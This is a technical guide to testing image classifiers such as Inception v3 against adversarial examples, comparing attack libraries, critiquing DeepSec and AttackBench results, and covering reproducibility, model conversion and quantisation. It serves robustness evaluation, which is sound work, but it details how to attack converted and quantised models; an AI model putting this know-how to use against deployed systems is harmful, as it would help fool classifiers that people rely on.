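Popularity is a poor guide to quality. AdvLib did much better than ART in the benchmark described below, but Ecosyste.ms' *adv-lib* lists 241 downloads for it in a month of 2025, while ART had 27,716 in a month. Package names are also easy to confuse: "torchattack" is a separate library from "torchattacks" and contains mostly transfer attacks. PyPI's *recent updates for torchattack* dates version 1.7.2 to December 2025.

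### What the library needs to know about the model

An attack library needs the range of valid pixel values, any preprocessing applied to them before they reach the network, and the network's output type (logits or probabilities). Libraries differ in how they take this information. The example in PyPI's *foolbox 0.5.0*, an early version, passes Foolbox a Keras model, the pixel limits 0 and 255, and the model's preprocessing function, so the attack can work on ordinary pixel values.

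Kim's *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch* tells Torchattacks users to put any normalisation inside the model, as ylhz's code does. A version of Torchattacks shown in PyPI's *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* also accepts normalised images, but only if the tester enters the means and standard deviations. Torchattacks needs the model to return one list of scores per image, so torchvision's Inception v3 must be in evaluation mode.

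Library developers have also made mistakes with these settings. Foolbox had a numerical fault when gradient attacks ran on Keras models that return probabilities; Safety's *Foolbox* lists it as fixed in version 0.14.0. According to Safety, CleverHans version 3 made attacks use logits and probabilities consistently, and a later update fixed a bug in PGD's ε setting. Results from older versions may contain errors that a current version won't reproduce.

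The example settings in a library's instructions aren't always suitable for a test. Kim's first example runs PGD with a budget of 8/255 and four steps of 2/255. Those steps add up to 8/255, which is half the minimum total distance for an attack with a random start.

### Why attack code from 2017 often fails

Much attack code from 2017, including Google's code for the adv, ens3 and ens4 checkpoints, needs TensorFlow 1. In that version, a program builds a graph of the whole computation and then runs it in a "session". TensorFlow 2 normally runs each operation immediately, and its developers removed or renamed many old functions and modules, including the module that contained TF-Slim. Old code therefore often stops when it tries to use one of them.

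The attack libraries have also changed. CleverHans' *Releases* lists 3.1.0 as the last version for TensorFlow 1 and Python 2, although version 4.0.0 keeps the old code in a separate folder. IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety* lists TensorFlow 1 and 2 as supported by ART, but a tester should confirm this for the current release.

The most faithful way to repeat an old test is to recreate its software environment, for example with TensorFlow 1.15 and Python 3.7, but recent graphics processors may not work with software that old. The alternative is a PyTorch port, such as ylhz's. The tester should compare the port's results with published ones before using it in a new test.

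### AttackBench: the same attack in different libraries

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to rank attacks, but it also compares libraries. Its 102 implementations come from the original researchers' code and six libraries: AdvLib, ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox and Torchattacks. The targets were the four ImageNet models described earlier and five CIFAR-10 models, one of them undefended. The paper gives a total of 815 runs, but its counts add up to 650.

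The benchmark keeps nearly all default settings. It wraps each model in code that counts forward and backward passes, stops the attack after 2,000 passes per image, and saves the best adversarial example found so far. It runs a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at ten perturbation sizes, doubling or halving the size until it has a range to search, then narrowing that range. This leaves about 200 passes, or 100 gradient steps, for each size.

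The optimality score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which needs only the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. If A is the area under the tested attack's robust accuracy curve and A* the area under the best one, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack leaves no correct answers. Suppose a model classifies all four test images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 6 and A* is the average of the four perturbation sizes, 3. Another attack needs 2, 3 and 4 steps for the first three images and fails on the last, which counts as 6. Its area is 3.75, so its score is (6 − 3.75) / (6 − 3), or 75%. The overall score is the average over all the models.

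One unusually hard image can raise every score. If the last image needed 60 steps instead of 6, the second attack would score 98%, even though it still fails on that image. So differences of a point or two near the top of the ranking mean little.

Much larger differences appeared between versions of the same attack. The L1 norm in the first row is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

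| Attack | Images and norm | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | CIFAR-10, L1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, about 26% |
| Auto-PGD | ImageNet, L-infinity | AdvLib, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |
| Auto-PGD | ImageNet, L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| Basic iterative method | CIFAR-10, L2 | Foolbox, about 88% | ART, 22.6% |

Cinà and colleagues trace the gap in the first row to restarts. ART's version runs from five random starting points by default, while the original uses one. The extra runs use up passes at the first few budgets, so the attack reaches the 2,000-pass limit before trying smaller budgets. Part of the gap therefore comes from the benchmark's limit. A tester who needs a result at only one budget, and doesn't limit the passes, might see a much smaller difference. In a 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues credit the 90.9% to AdvLib, but AdvLib's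 version averaged about 81% in the earlier results.

On ImageNet, the original code is weaker than AdvLib's version. The original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses DLR. The loss probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity norm, and the basic iterative method, which also normally uses cross-entropy, scored 98% on the same ImageNet models.

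The pass limit doesn't explain the last row either. ART's version made about 800 forward passes per image and Foolbox's about 1,000, which is too small a difference to account for the 65-point gap. The paper gives no cause for the gap.

Simple attacks give more consistent results across libraries. The fast gradient sign method had identical L-infinity scores in five libraries on every CIFAR-10 model. Kim's comparison of Torchattacks, Foolbox and ART, on only 50 CIFAR-10 images, shows the same pattern for PGD. But with Carlini and Wagner's attack, one defended model's accuracy was 14%, 32% and 24% in the three libraries. Kim, who developed Torchattacks, credits it with the highest success rate, but it fooled more images partly by changing them more. Its perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for Foolbox.

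Most of the top-ranked attacks in AttackBench came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original researchers' code, but these sources also contain some weak implementations. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, AdvLib's L2 version of PGD scored 29.4%, compared with 86.4% for Foolbox's. AdvLib has a speed advantage because it is the only one of the six libraries that allows a different budget for each image in a batch. With the same number of passes, its Auto-PGD took about a quarter as long on ImageNet as Foolbox's basic iterative method.

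Cinà and colleagues also found errors and gaps in the code:

- The original code for an attack that follows the decision boundary crashes unless every starting image is misclassified.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes if a label in the batch equals the number of classes. This can happen if someone uses labels for 1,001 classes with a 1,000-output model.
- Torchattacks' FAB crashes with the L1 norm because the code for that case is missing.
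- Foolbox's L0 version of FMN, a minimum-norm attack, crashes during its projection step.
- ART's version of JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, has no untargeted mode.

At least a tester will notice a crash. An attack that runs to the end but works badly is harder to detect.

### What went wrong with DeepSec

The best-known case of faulty attack code is DeepSec, a 2019 platform for which Ling and colleagues rewrote many published attacks and defences. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, compared some of its success rates on MNIST with results from other code:

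| Attack | DeepSec | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 30.4% | 66%, from Carlini's own version on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, from CleverHans |
| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100%, from an earlier paper |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, from an earlier paper |

The first row is the strongest evidence because both versions attacked the same model. Carlini checked four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. The defence was adversarial training with PGD, and DeepSec's version mixed in unaltered images, used too small a network and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

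DeepSec made adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them against the defended ones, so it measured transfer, although it described the test as white-box. It also averaged results over attacks with different norms, and that average doesn't describe any real attacker.

One comparison ranked two attacks in the wrong order because their success rates were calculated on different sets of images. Against an adversarially trained model, a single step towards the least likely class had a success rate of 39%, and the iterative version had 16.3%. The first rate covers only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, while the second covers all 1,000. The single-step attack therefore fooled the defended model with about 52 images, and the iterative attack with 163.

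Carlini recommends comparing any rewritten attack with existing code, and points out that CleverHans already had correct versions of the attacks he checked. He helped to develop CleverHans, but the advice is sound whichever library a tester uses.

A tester can compare two implementations quickly by running both on the same 100 images, with the same budget, loss, steps and restarts, and looking at the images on which only one succeeds. Counting the backward passes also helps, since an attack that should take 100 steps needs about 100 of them. The tester should check the labels and perturbation sizes of the returned images with separate code, because a fault in the library may also affect the success rate it reports.

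### Why two runs can differ

Random starts, random target labels and random search all use a random number generator, and setting its seed makes the random numbers repeatable. The seed made almost no difference in the four AutoAttack runs described earlier. But when Carlini ran DeepSec's fast gradient sign attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

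A standard deviation of 6.8 points is odd, because the standard method has no random step. Carlini doesn't identify the cause, and drawing a new random set of 1,000 images each time would account for only about 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same attack could easily differ by 15 points. DeepSec reports no error bars, so many of the differences between its attacks could be due to chance.

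Faulty code can make an attack depend on batch size, which shouldn't matter when the model is in evaluation mode. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* notes that version 2.4.0 fixed an error in the gradients of PyTorch models that had affected DeepFool whenever a batch contained more than one image.

In a more extreme case from AttackBench, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes with 128 CIFAR-10 images per batch, so it never computed a gradient. With no limit on the perturbation, it succeeded on 5.2% of images on the undefended model, probably ones the model already got wrong. With one image per batch, it was among the best L-infinity attacks, with an optimality of about 98.5%. Cinà and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also list an L-infinity optimality of 66% for the failed run, although by their formula an attack that changes nothing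 should score zero. A tester should therefore check the success rate and pass counts as well as the optimality score, and try a few images both singly and in a batch.

Many programs save time by using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, but the lower precision can interfere with an attack. In the common float16 format, a gradient smaller than about 0.00000003 becomes zero, which can stall an attack on a very confident model. Another format, bfloat16, can't represent differences smaller than about 1/256 for pixel values between 0.5 and 1. That is roughly one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so rounding could erase much of a small perturbation. Using 32-bit numbers for the image, the gradient and the model avoids both problems.

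Even with a fixed seed and 32-bit numbers, a graphics processor may give slightly different results on each run, because it adds many numbers in parallel and the order of the additions can change the rounding. The difference is negligible for most calculations, but a gradient sign attack uses only the sign of each slope. If rounding turns a slope of 0.0000001 into −0.0000001, the attack moves that pixel value the opposite way. The pixel values of the final images can then differ noticeably between runs, even if the success rate barely changes.

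Kim recommends setting torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic to True to get the same adversarial examples each time. This setting covers only some operations, and PyTorch's torch.use_deterministic_algorithms covers more. Published measurements of how much precision or non-deterministic operations change an attack's success rate are hard to find. A tester can measure the effect of non-deterministic operations by running the same attack several times with the same seed.

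### A record for repeating the test

The documentation of CleverHans asks researchers to use a numbered release when they report results. The version number alone isn't enough, because so much depends on the settings. Here is a specimen record for the white-box threat model described earlier:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | torchvision's pretrained Inception v3, from the file ending in 0cc3c7bd, with its full SHA-256 hash. It returns 1,000 logits and is in evaluation mode. |
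| Preprocessing | Shorter side resized to 342 pixels with bilinear interpolation, centre crop of 299 × 299, values from 0 to 1. ImageNet normalisation is inside the model and transform_input is on. |
| Accuracy before the attack | 38,647 of 50,000 images |
| Software and hardware | AdvLib 0.2.2, the exact versions of Python, PyTorch, torchvision and CUDA, and the model of graphics processor |
| Attack | Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on the 0 to 1 scale. It aims at nine wrong labels, with 100 steps and one start for each. |
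| Numerical settings | 32-bit numbers, batches of 50 images, deterministic operations on |
| Seeds | 0 for Python, NumPy and PyTorch |
| Images | The file names of all 50,000 validation images in the order tested, with their labels numbered from 0 |
| Saved results | The altered images as 32-bit arrays, with a hash for each file. A separate table gives each image's label before and after the attack and its largest change. |

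The tester should write down any settings left at their defaults, since a later version of the library may change them. The altered images would take up about 54 gigabytes. Storing them as 8-bit files would reduce this to about 13 gigabytes before compression, but rounding could change some labels. If 54 gigabytes is too much to publish, the tester can share the full table and the arrays for 1,000 randomly chosen images, which take up about 1.1 gigabytes.

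Someone repeating the test should first run the saved images through their own copy of the model. If the labels don't match the table, the problem is in the model or its preprocessing. If they match but a new run of the attack gives a different success rate, the likely cause is the attack software, its settings or random variation.

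## What changes when a model is converted to another format

Researchers usually attack Inception v3 in the framework where they trained or downloaded it, such as PyTorch. A phone app or web service often runs a converted copy. Conversion can change the model's labels, hide its gradients or round its numbers, so robust accuracy measured on the original may not hold for the copy that people use.

### What each kind of file holds

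Some model files contain only weights, so the software that loads them needs separate code to define the layers. Others also contain the computation graph, which lists every operation and how they connect. The last column shows whether a tester can get the gradient that white-box attacks need.

| Format | What the file holds | Gradient for the image |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow checkpoint | Weights | Yes, once code has rebuilt the network |
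| PyTorch .pth | Usually weights only | As above |
| .safetensors | Weights only, with no executable code | As above |
| Keras .h5 | Weights, often with a description of the layers | Yes |
| TensorFlow frozen graph | Graph, with the weights stored as constants | Usually, inside TensorFlow |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Graph, weights, and named inputs and outputs | Usually, inside TensorFlow |
| ONNX | Graph of standard operations, and weights | Not in the usual software for running it, but often after conversion to PyTorch |
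| TensorFlow Lite (TFLite) | Compact graph and weights for phones and small devices | No |
| Core ML | Graph and weights for Apple devices | No |

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common format that many frameworks can write and many devices can run. According to *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a converter loads the model, replaces each operation with an ONNX equivalent, simplifies the graph, writes the ONNX file and may then check it. The replacement isn't always one for one. For example, PyTorch has a single function that returns both the largest value in a row and its position, while ONNX needs two operations for this.

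The simplifying step can change the stored weights without changing what the model computes. In evaluation mode, Inception v3's batch normalisation multiplies each filter's output by a constant. A converter can multiply the filter's weights by that constant in advance and drop the extra step. A tester who compares the two files weight by weight will find differences that don't matter.

Resizing, cropping and normalisation usually stay outside the graph, so whoever runs the converted file has to reproduce them. An exception is torchvision's transform_input step, which is part of the model's own code and goes into the ONNX graph if it is on during export. The converted model then expects images with ImageNet normalisation, whereas a model exported with the step off expects values from −1 to 1. The file's name does not show which input the model expects.

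The lack of gradients in TFLite is a software limitation and doesn't protect the model. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) notes that attackers can easily extract such models from mobile apps. Its tool automatically converted 92.6% of 244 TFLite models back into versions that provide gradients. A developer who tests a TFLite model only with black-box attacks, which don't need gradients, may therefore underestimate the risk.

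### Faults that conversion introduces

In *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023), Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues measured how often conversion changes a model's labels. They took pretrained copies of Inception v3, ResNet-101 and MobileNet v2 in PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TFLite, and converted each copy to the other three frameworks. Of the 36 conversions, 11 crashed, 15 produced a model that labelled some images differently from the original, and 10 produced no differences.

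The worst case was ResNet-101 converted from TFLite to Keras, which labeled every image differently from the original model. This 100% figure is from the March 2024 version of the paper, and other versions give 72% or 83% as the largest disagreement.

The same team later built a tool that finds and repairs such faults. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool found 755 faults in the 15 bad conversions and repaired 462, which fixed or greatly improved 14 of the 15 models. The tool completely repaired two conversions of Inception v3. Before the repair, the copy converted from PyTorch to Keras disagreed with the original on 32.38% of images, and the copy converted from TensorFlow to TFLite on 4.36%.

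If someone attacked that Keras copy and counted every change from the original model's label as a success, the success rate would be about 32% before the attack began. The TFLite fault would be much easier to miss because it affected only 240 of 5,500 images. In one, the label changed from wallet to purse, and in another from wallaby to Italian greyhound. Louloudakis and colleagues traced the fault to the converter, which had changed some weights by up to 0.01, far more than 32-bit rounding would cause. When they restored the original weights, the differences disappeared.

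The team read 40 reports of conversion problems on developer forums to decide what the repair tool should look for. The causes included wrong preprocessing, wrong input sizes, altered weights, altered layer settings and altered graphs. Some of these errors give no warning. In one test, ResNet-101 was converted from PyTorch to TFLite with its input size set to 299 instead of 224. The conversion finished normally, but the converted model's predictions differed from the original's on 37% of images.

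Conversion can also put an image's dimensions in the wrong order. PyTorch stores an image as colour channels, height and width, while TensorFlow normally stores it as height, width and colour channels. A converter that moves the channels to the front might also swap height and width by mistake. Because Inception v3's input is square, the result still has the expected shape of 3 × 299 × 299 and causes no error, but the network receives an image flipped along its diagonal.

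Jajal and colleagues studied 200 problems that users had reported with the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters for ONNX, 100 for each. In 56% of them the converter crashed, and in 33% it produced a model that ran but gave wrong results. About three-quarters of the problems arose while the converter was replacing operations. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how often conversion fails.

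The same paper gives a better idea of the risk for ordinary models. Only 20 of 1,605 conversions of real models, about 1%, gave outputs that didn't match the original's. The rate was 9% among artificial networks that the researchers had generated with unusual combinations of operations.

This result looks much better than 15 bad conversions out of 36, but the two studies tested different things. Jajal and colleagues converted models only into ONNX and compared the outputs on sample inputs that the models' owners supplied. Louloudakis and colleagues often converted a model into ONNX and then out again with a second tool, and compared labels on thousands of photographs. A direct export of Inception v3 to ONNX is therefore probably safe in most cases, but a chain of converters needs much more checking.

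### An attack that seemed to work better on Core ML

In a study published in 2022, researchers converted classifiers of small images, including LeNet-5 and ResNet-18, to ONNX and Core ML to test whether conversion affects attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same in both formats, and the ONNX copies also behaved almost like the originals under attack. But the success rate of the fast gradient sign method rose from 46% and 43% on two of the originals to 90% and 89% on their Core ML copies. The researchers concluded that Core ML models are more vulnerable.

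Converting a model to another format is unlikely by itself to double an attack's success rate while leaving ordinary accuracy intact. If a Core ML file holds the same weights and operations as the original, it computes the same function, and an image that fools one should fool the other. Core ML often uses 16-bit numbers, but the resulting errors are small and might change the labels of only a few borderline images.

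A fault in how the attacked images reached the Core ML copies would explain the numbers better. Attack software usually produces decimals between 0 and 1, while a Core ML model with image input takes whole numbers from 0 to 255 and applies its own scaling. If someone converts the decimals to whole numbers without multiplying by 255 first, every value becomes 0 or 1 and the image is almost black. This fault might not have affected the unaltered images if the researchers loaded them from ordinary files.

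The rates are also suspicious. Small-image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes, so random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. If the study used datasets like these, its Core ML copies did no better than chance on the attacked images, as one would expect if the images were unreadable.

None of this proves there was a fault. A test would be to send unaltered images through exactly the same steps as the attacked ones, as arrays from the attack software with a budget of zero. If the Core ML copies also misclassified about 90% of those, the attack would have contributed little to the result.

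### What 8-bit rounding does

Many converted models use 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals, which makes the file about a quarter of the size and lets cheap chips run it. This is called quantisation. The converter chooses a step size s and an offset z for each group of numbers, and replaces a value x with

q = round(x / s) + z

where q is one of 256 whole numbers. The model then treats q as standing for s × (q − z).

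Quantisation can weaken a small perturbation or strengthen a slightly larger one. If the step size s is 0.02, a value of 1.000 inside the network is exactly 50 steps. If an attack raises the value to 1.009, it still rounds to 50 steps and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 1.011, it rounds to 51 steps, or 1.02, which nearly doubles the change.

Rounding the image itself matters less than rounding between layers, which causes the extra loss. An Inception v3 input that runs from −1 to 1 in 256 levels has one level for each step on the 0 to 255 scale, so a perturbation that survived being saved as an ordinary image file will normally survive this rounding too.

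*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding also turns a smooth function into a step function, whose slope is zero or undefined. Ordinary gradient attacks therefore stall, as they do against the rounding defences described earlier. Attacks that estimate the gradient from queries also work less well, because two slightly different images often produce identical scores.

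Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, estimated the gradients of a small CIFAR-10 network meant for microcontrollers by making small changes to its input. On average, 70% of the estimated gradient values were zero in the 32-bit version, 73% in a 16-bit integer version and 88% in the 8-bit version.

A model whose gradients are mostly zero can appear very robust in a careless test. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) found that Carlini and Wagner's attack and a related one barely reduced the accuracy of quantised ResNets, but greatly reduced that of the full-precision versions. The paper attributes this to masked gradients and warns that other attacks could get around the masking.

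An experiment in *Defensive Quantization* (2019) shows one of the warning signs described earlier, a black-box attack that works better than a white-box one. A 2-bit network kept 71.0% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 61.6% under the black-box one. A second 2-bit network with a different activation function showed the normal order, with 48.9% accuracy under the white-box attack and 59.4% under the black-box one, and was no more robust than a full-precision model.

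### Do attacks carry over between the two versions?

An attacker can avoid the quantised model's step-like function by making adversarial examples on a full-precision model and using them against the quantised one. Published results conflict on how well this works. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) notes similar conflicts among studies of quantisation in general.

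The most recent experiment found no real difference in vulnerability between an 8-bit model and its full-precision version. Huckelberry and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the labels from an 8-bit CIFAR-10 model. They sent it 50,000 images, trained a full-precision surrogate on the labels it returned, and ran PGD on the surrogate with a budget of 8/255. Although the surrogate agreed with the target on only about five images in six, the altered images reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and the full-precision version's from 84.8% to 40.2%.

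In Huckelberry and colleagues' figures, this attack worked about equally well on the 8-bit and full-precision models, which doesn't support their claim that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. They base the claim on a comparison with other attacks, which did much worse on the 8-bit model than on the full-precision one. But those results come from Costa and Pinto, whose version of the Square Attack changed each value by only about a third as much. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* similarly claims that transfer attacks often work better against quantised models than full-precision ones.

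*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that a full-precision surrogate's smooth gradients also point in roughly the right direction for the quantised model. That explains why attacks transfer, but not why they would transfer better.

Adversarial patches lose some of their effect when a model is converted to lower precision. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that one patch attack on a vision transformer succeeded 91.8% of the time at 32 bits and 62.1% at 8 bits. The 8-bit rate is still high, as the paper says, but the drop of about 30 points is substantial.

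Costa and Pinto's results help explain why studies disagree. Their CIFAR-10 model started at 88.3% accuracy in the 32-bit version and 87.5% in the 8-bit version. These are the accuracies that remained after each attack. A dash marks white-box attacks, which they couldn't run directly on the 8-bit model.

| Attack | 32-bit model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, images made on the 32-bit model |
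|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0% | – | 5.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | – | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |

Testing the 8-bit model with only the Square Attack would make it look much more robust than it is. Images that the same attack made on the 32-bit model were far more effective against it, and AutoAttack's images worked almost as well on the 8-bit model as on the original.

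Most of the attacks that transferred badly search for the smallest perturbation. Their images lie just past the decision boundary, so saving them to a file often undoes the attack. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) similarly found that quantised models did slightly better than full-precision ones when the budget was between 0.01 and 0.02, but all of them failed at larger budgets.

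Costa and Pinto's own data cast doubt on their conclusion that quantisation moves images further from the decision boundary. They drew it from the Boundary Attack, which needed an average L2 perturbation of 1.38 on the 8-bit model and only 0.19 on the 32-bit one. But AutoAttack's transferred images had an average perturbation of 0.17 and left the 8-bit model with 9.8% accuracy. Most images therefore had adversarial examples with much smaller perturbations, which the Boundary Attack had failed to find.

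The study's other conclusion is that quantisation makes the gradients point in unrelated directions. This is based on a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the 32-bit and 16-bit CIFAR-10 models, where 1 would mean the same direction. An error in rebuilding the 16-bit model to measure its gradients seems at least as likely, because the two models had almost identical accuracy and PGD images made on one worked equally well on the other.

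ImageNet results are closer to the case of Inception v3. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, compared three ImageNet networks with their 8-bit versions:

| Network | Original accuracy | 8-bit accuracy | Images that only one version got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 7.9% |

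The 8-bit version of ResNet-50 was only two points less accurate than the original because most of the changes cancelled out. It got 1,510 images wrong that the original had right, but corrected 925 of the original's mistakes. When Hao and colleagues ran PGD on the 8-bit version, many of the altered images fooled the original too. They also showed that an attacker can make images that fool only the 8-bit version, so checking suspicious images on the original doesn't reliably detect an attack.

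Earlier work found less transfer. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial examples transferred very poorly between full-precision and quantised models, but still concluded that quantisation alone offers poor protection.

### How to test a converted model

The tester should start with unaltered images and give both versions the same pixel values, adjusted for any difference in the scale or the order of height, width and colour channels that each version expects. This separates faults in the model from faults in the preprocessing. The tester should then repeat the comparison from the original image files, using each version's own preprocessing.

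A 32-bit copy of a model should produce nearly the same logits as the original. Jajal and colleagues used a maximum difference of 0.0000001, but that is too strict for Inception v3. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10 are already about 0.000001 apart, so a harmless change in the order of additions could fail the test. Another tool they mention allows a difference of 0.001, which is more realistic. The logits of an 8-bit copy will differ by much more, so it is better to compare its predicted labels with the original's.

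The tester should count the images on which the labels differ as well as compare the two accuracies, because newly wrong labels can be offset by newly correct ones. If a 32-bit copy disagrees with the original on more than a few of the 50,000 validation images, something has probably gone wrong. When the conversion went through several formats, running the same images through each intermediate file shows where the labels first change. Comparing the outputs layer by layer can then narrow down the cause.

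Once the results on unaltered images make sense, the tester can run saved adversarial images through both the original and the converted model. The set should include images from a fixed-budget attack such as Auto-PGD, because images from minimum-norm attacks often transfer badly. It should also include unaltered images saved and loaded in the same way. The tester should compute the success rate only on images that both versions label correctly without an attack, and report how many images were excluded.

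The last step is to attack the converted model. If its format doesn't provide gradients, the tester can rebuild the model in PyTorch or TensorFlow from the converted weights, not the original ones. For an 8-bit model, the attack can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get a useful gradient through the rounding. The rebuilt copy doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the tester checks every altered image on the converted file. A query attack on that file is also useful because it doesn't depend on the copy.

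An image counts as a failure for the converted model if any of these attacks fools it, including the replayed images. The pattern of results can also reveal a faulty test:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The versions disagree on many unaltered images | A fault in the conversion or preprocessing, or very coarse rounding |
| Replayed images work much better on the copy than on the original | The images may be reaching the copy on the wrong scale |
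| Replayed images beat a direct attack on the copy | The direct attack is failing, probably because of missing gradients |
| Replayed images fail, but a direct attack succeeds | The saved images were too closely fitted to the original |
| Both replayed images and direct attacks fail on the copy, but the original is easy to fool | The rebuilt copy may be inaccurate, so the tester should check its logits before calling the model robust |

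The test record should name the converter and its version, every intermediate format, the number of bits and the device. For an 8-bit model, it should also identify the images the converter used to choose step sizes, since a different set can change how the same weights are rounded.
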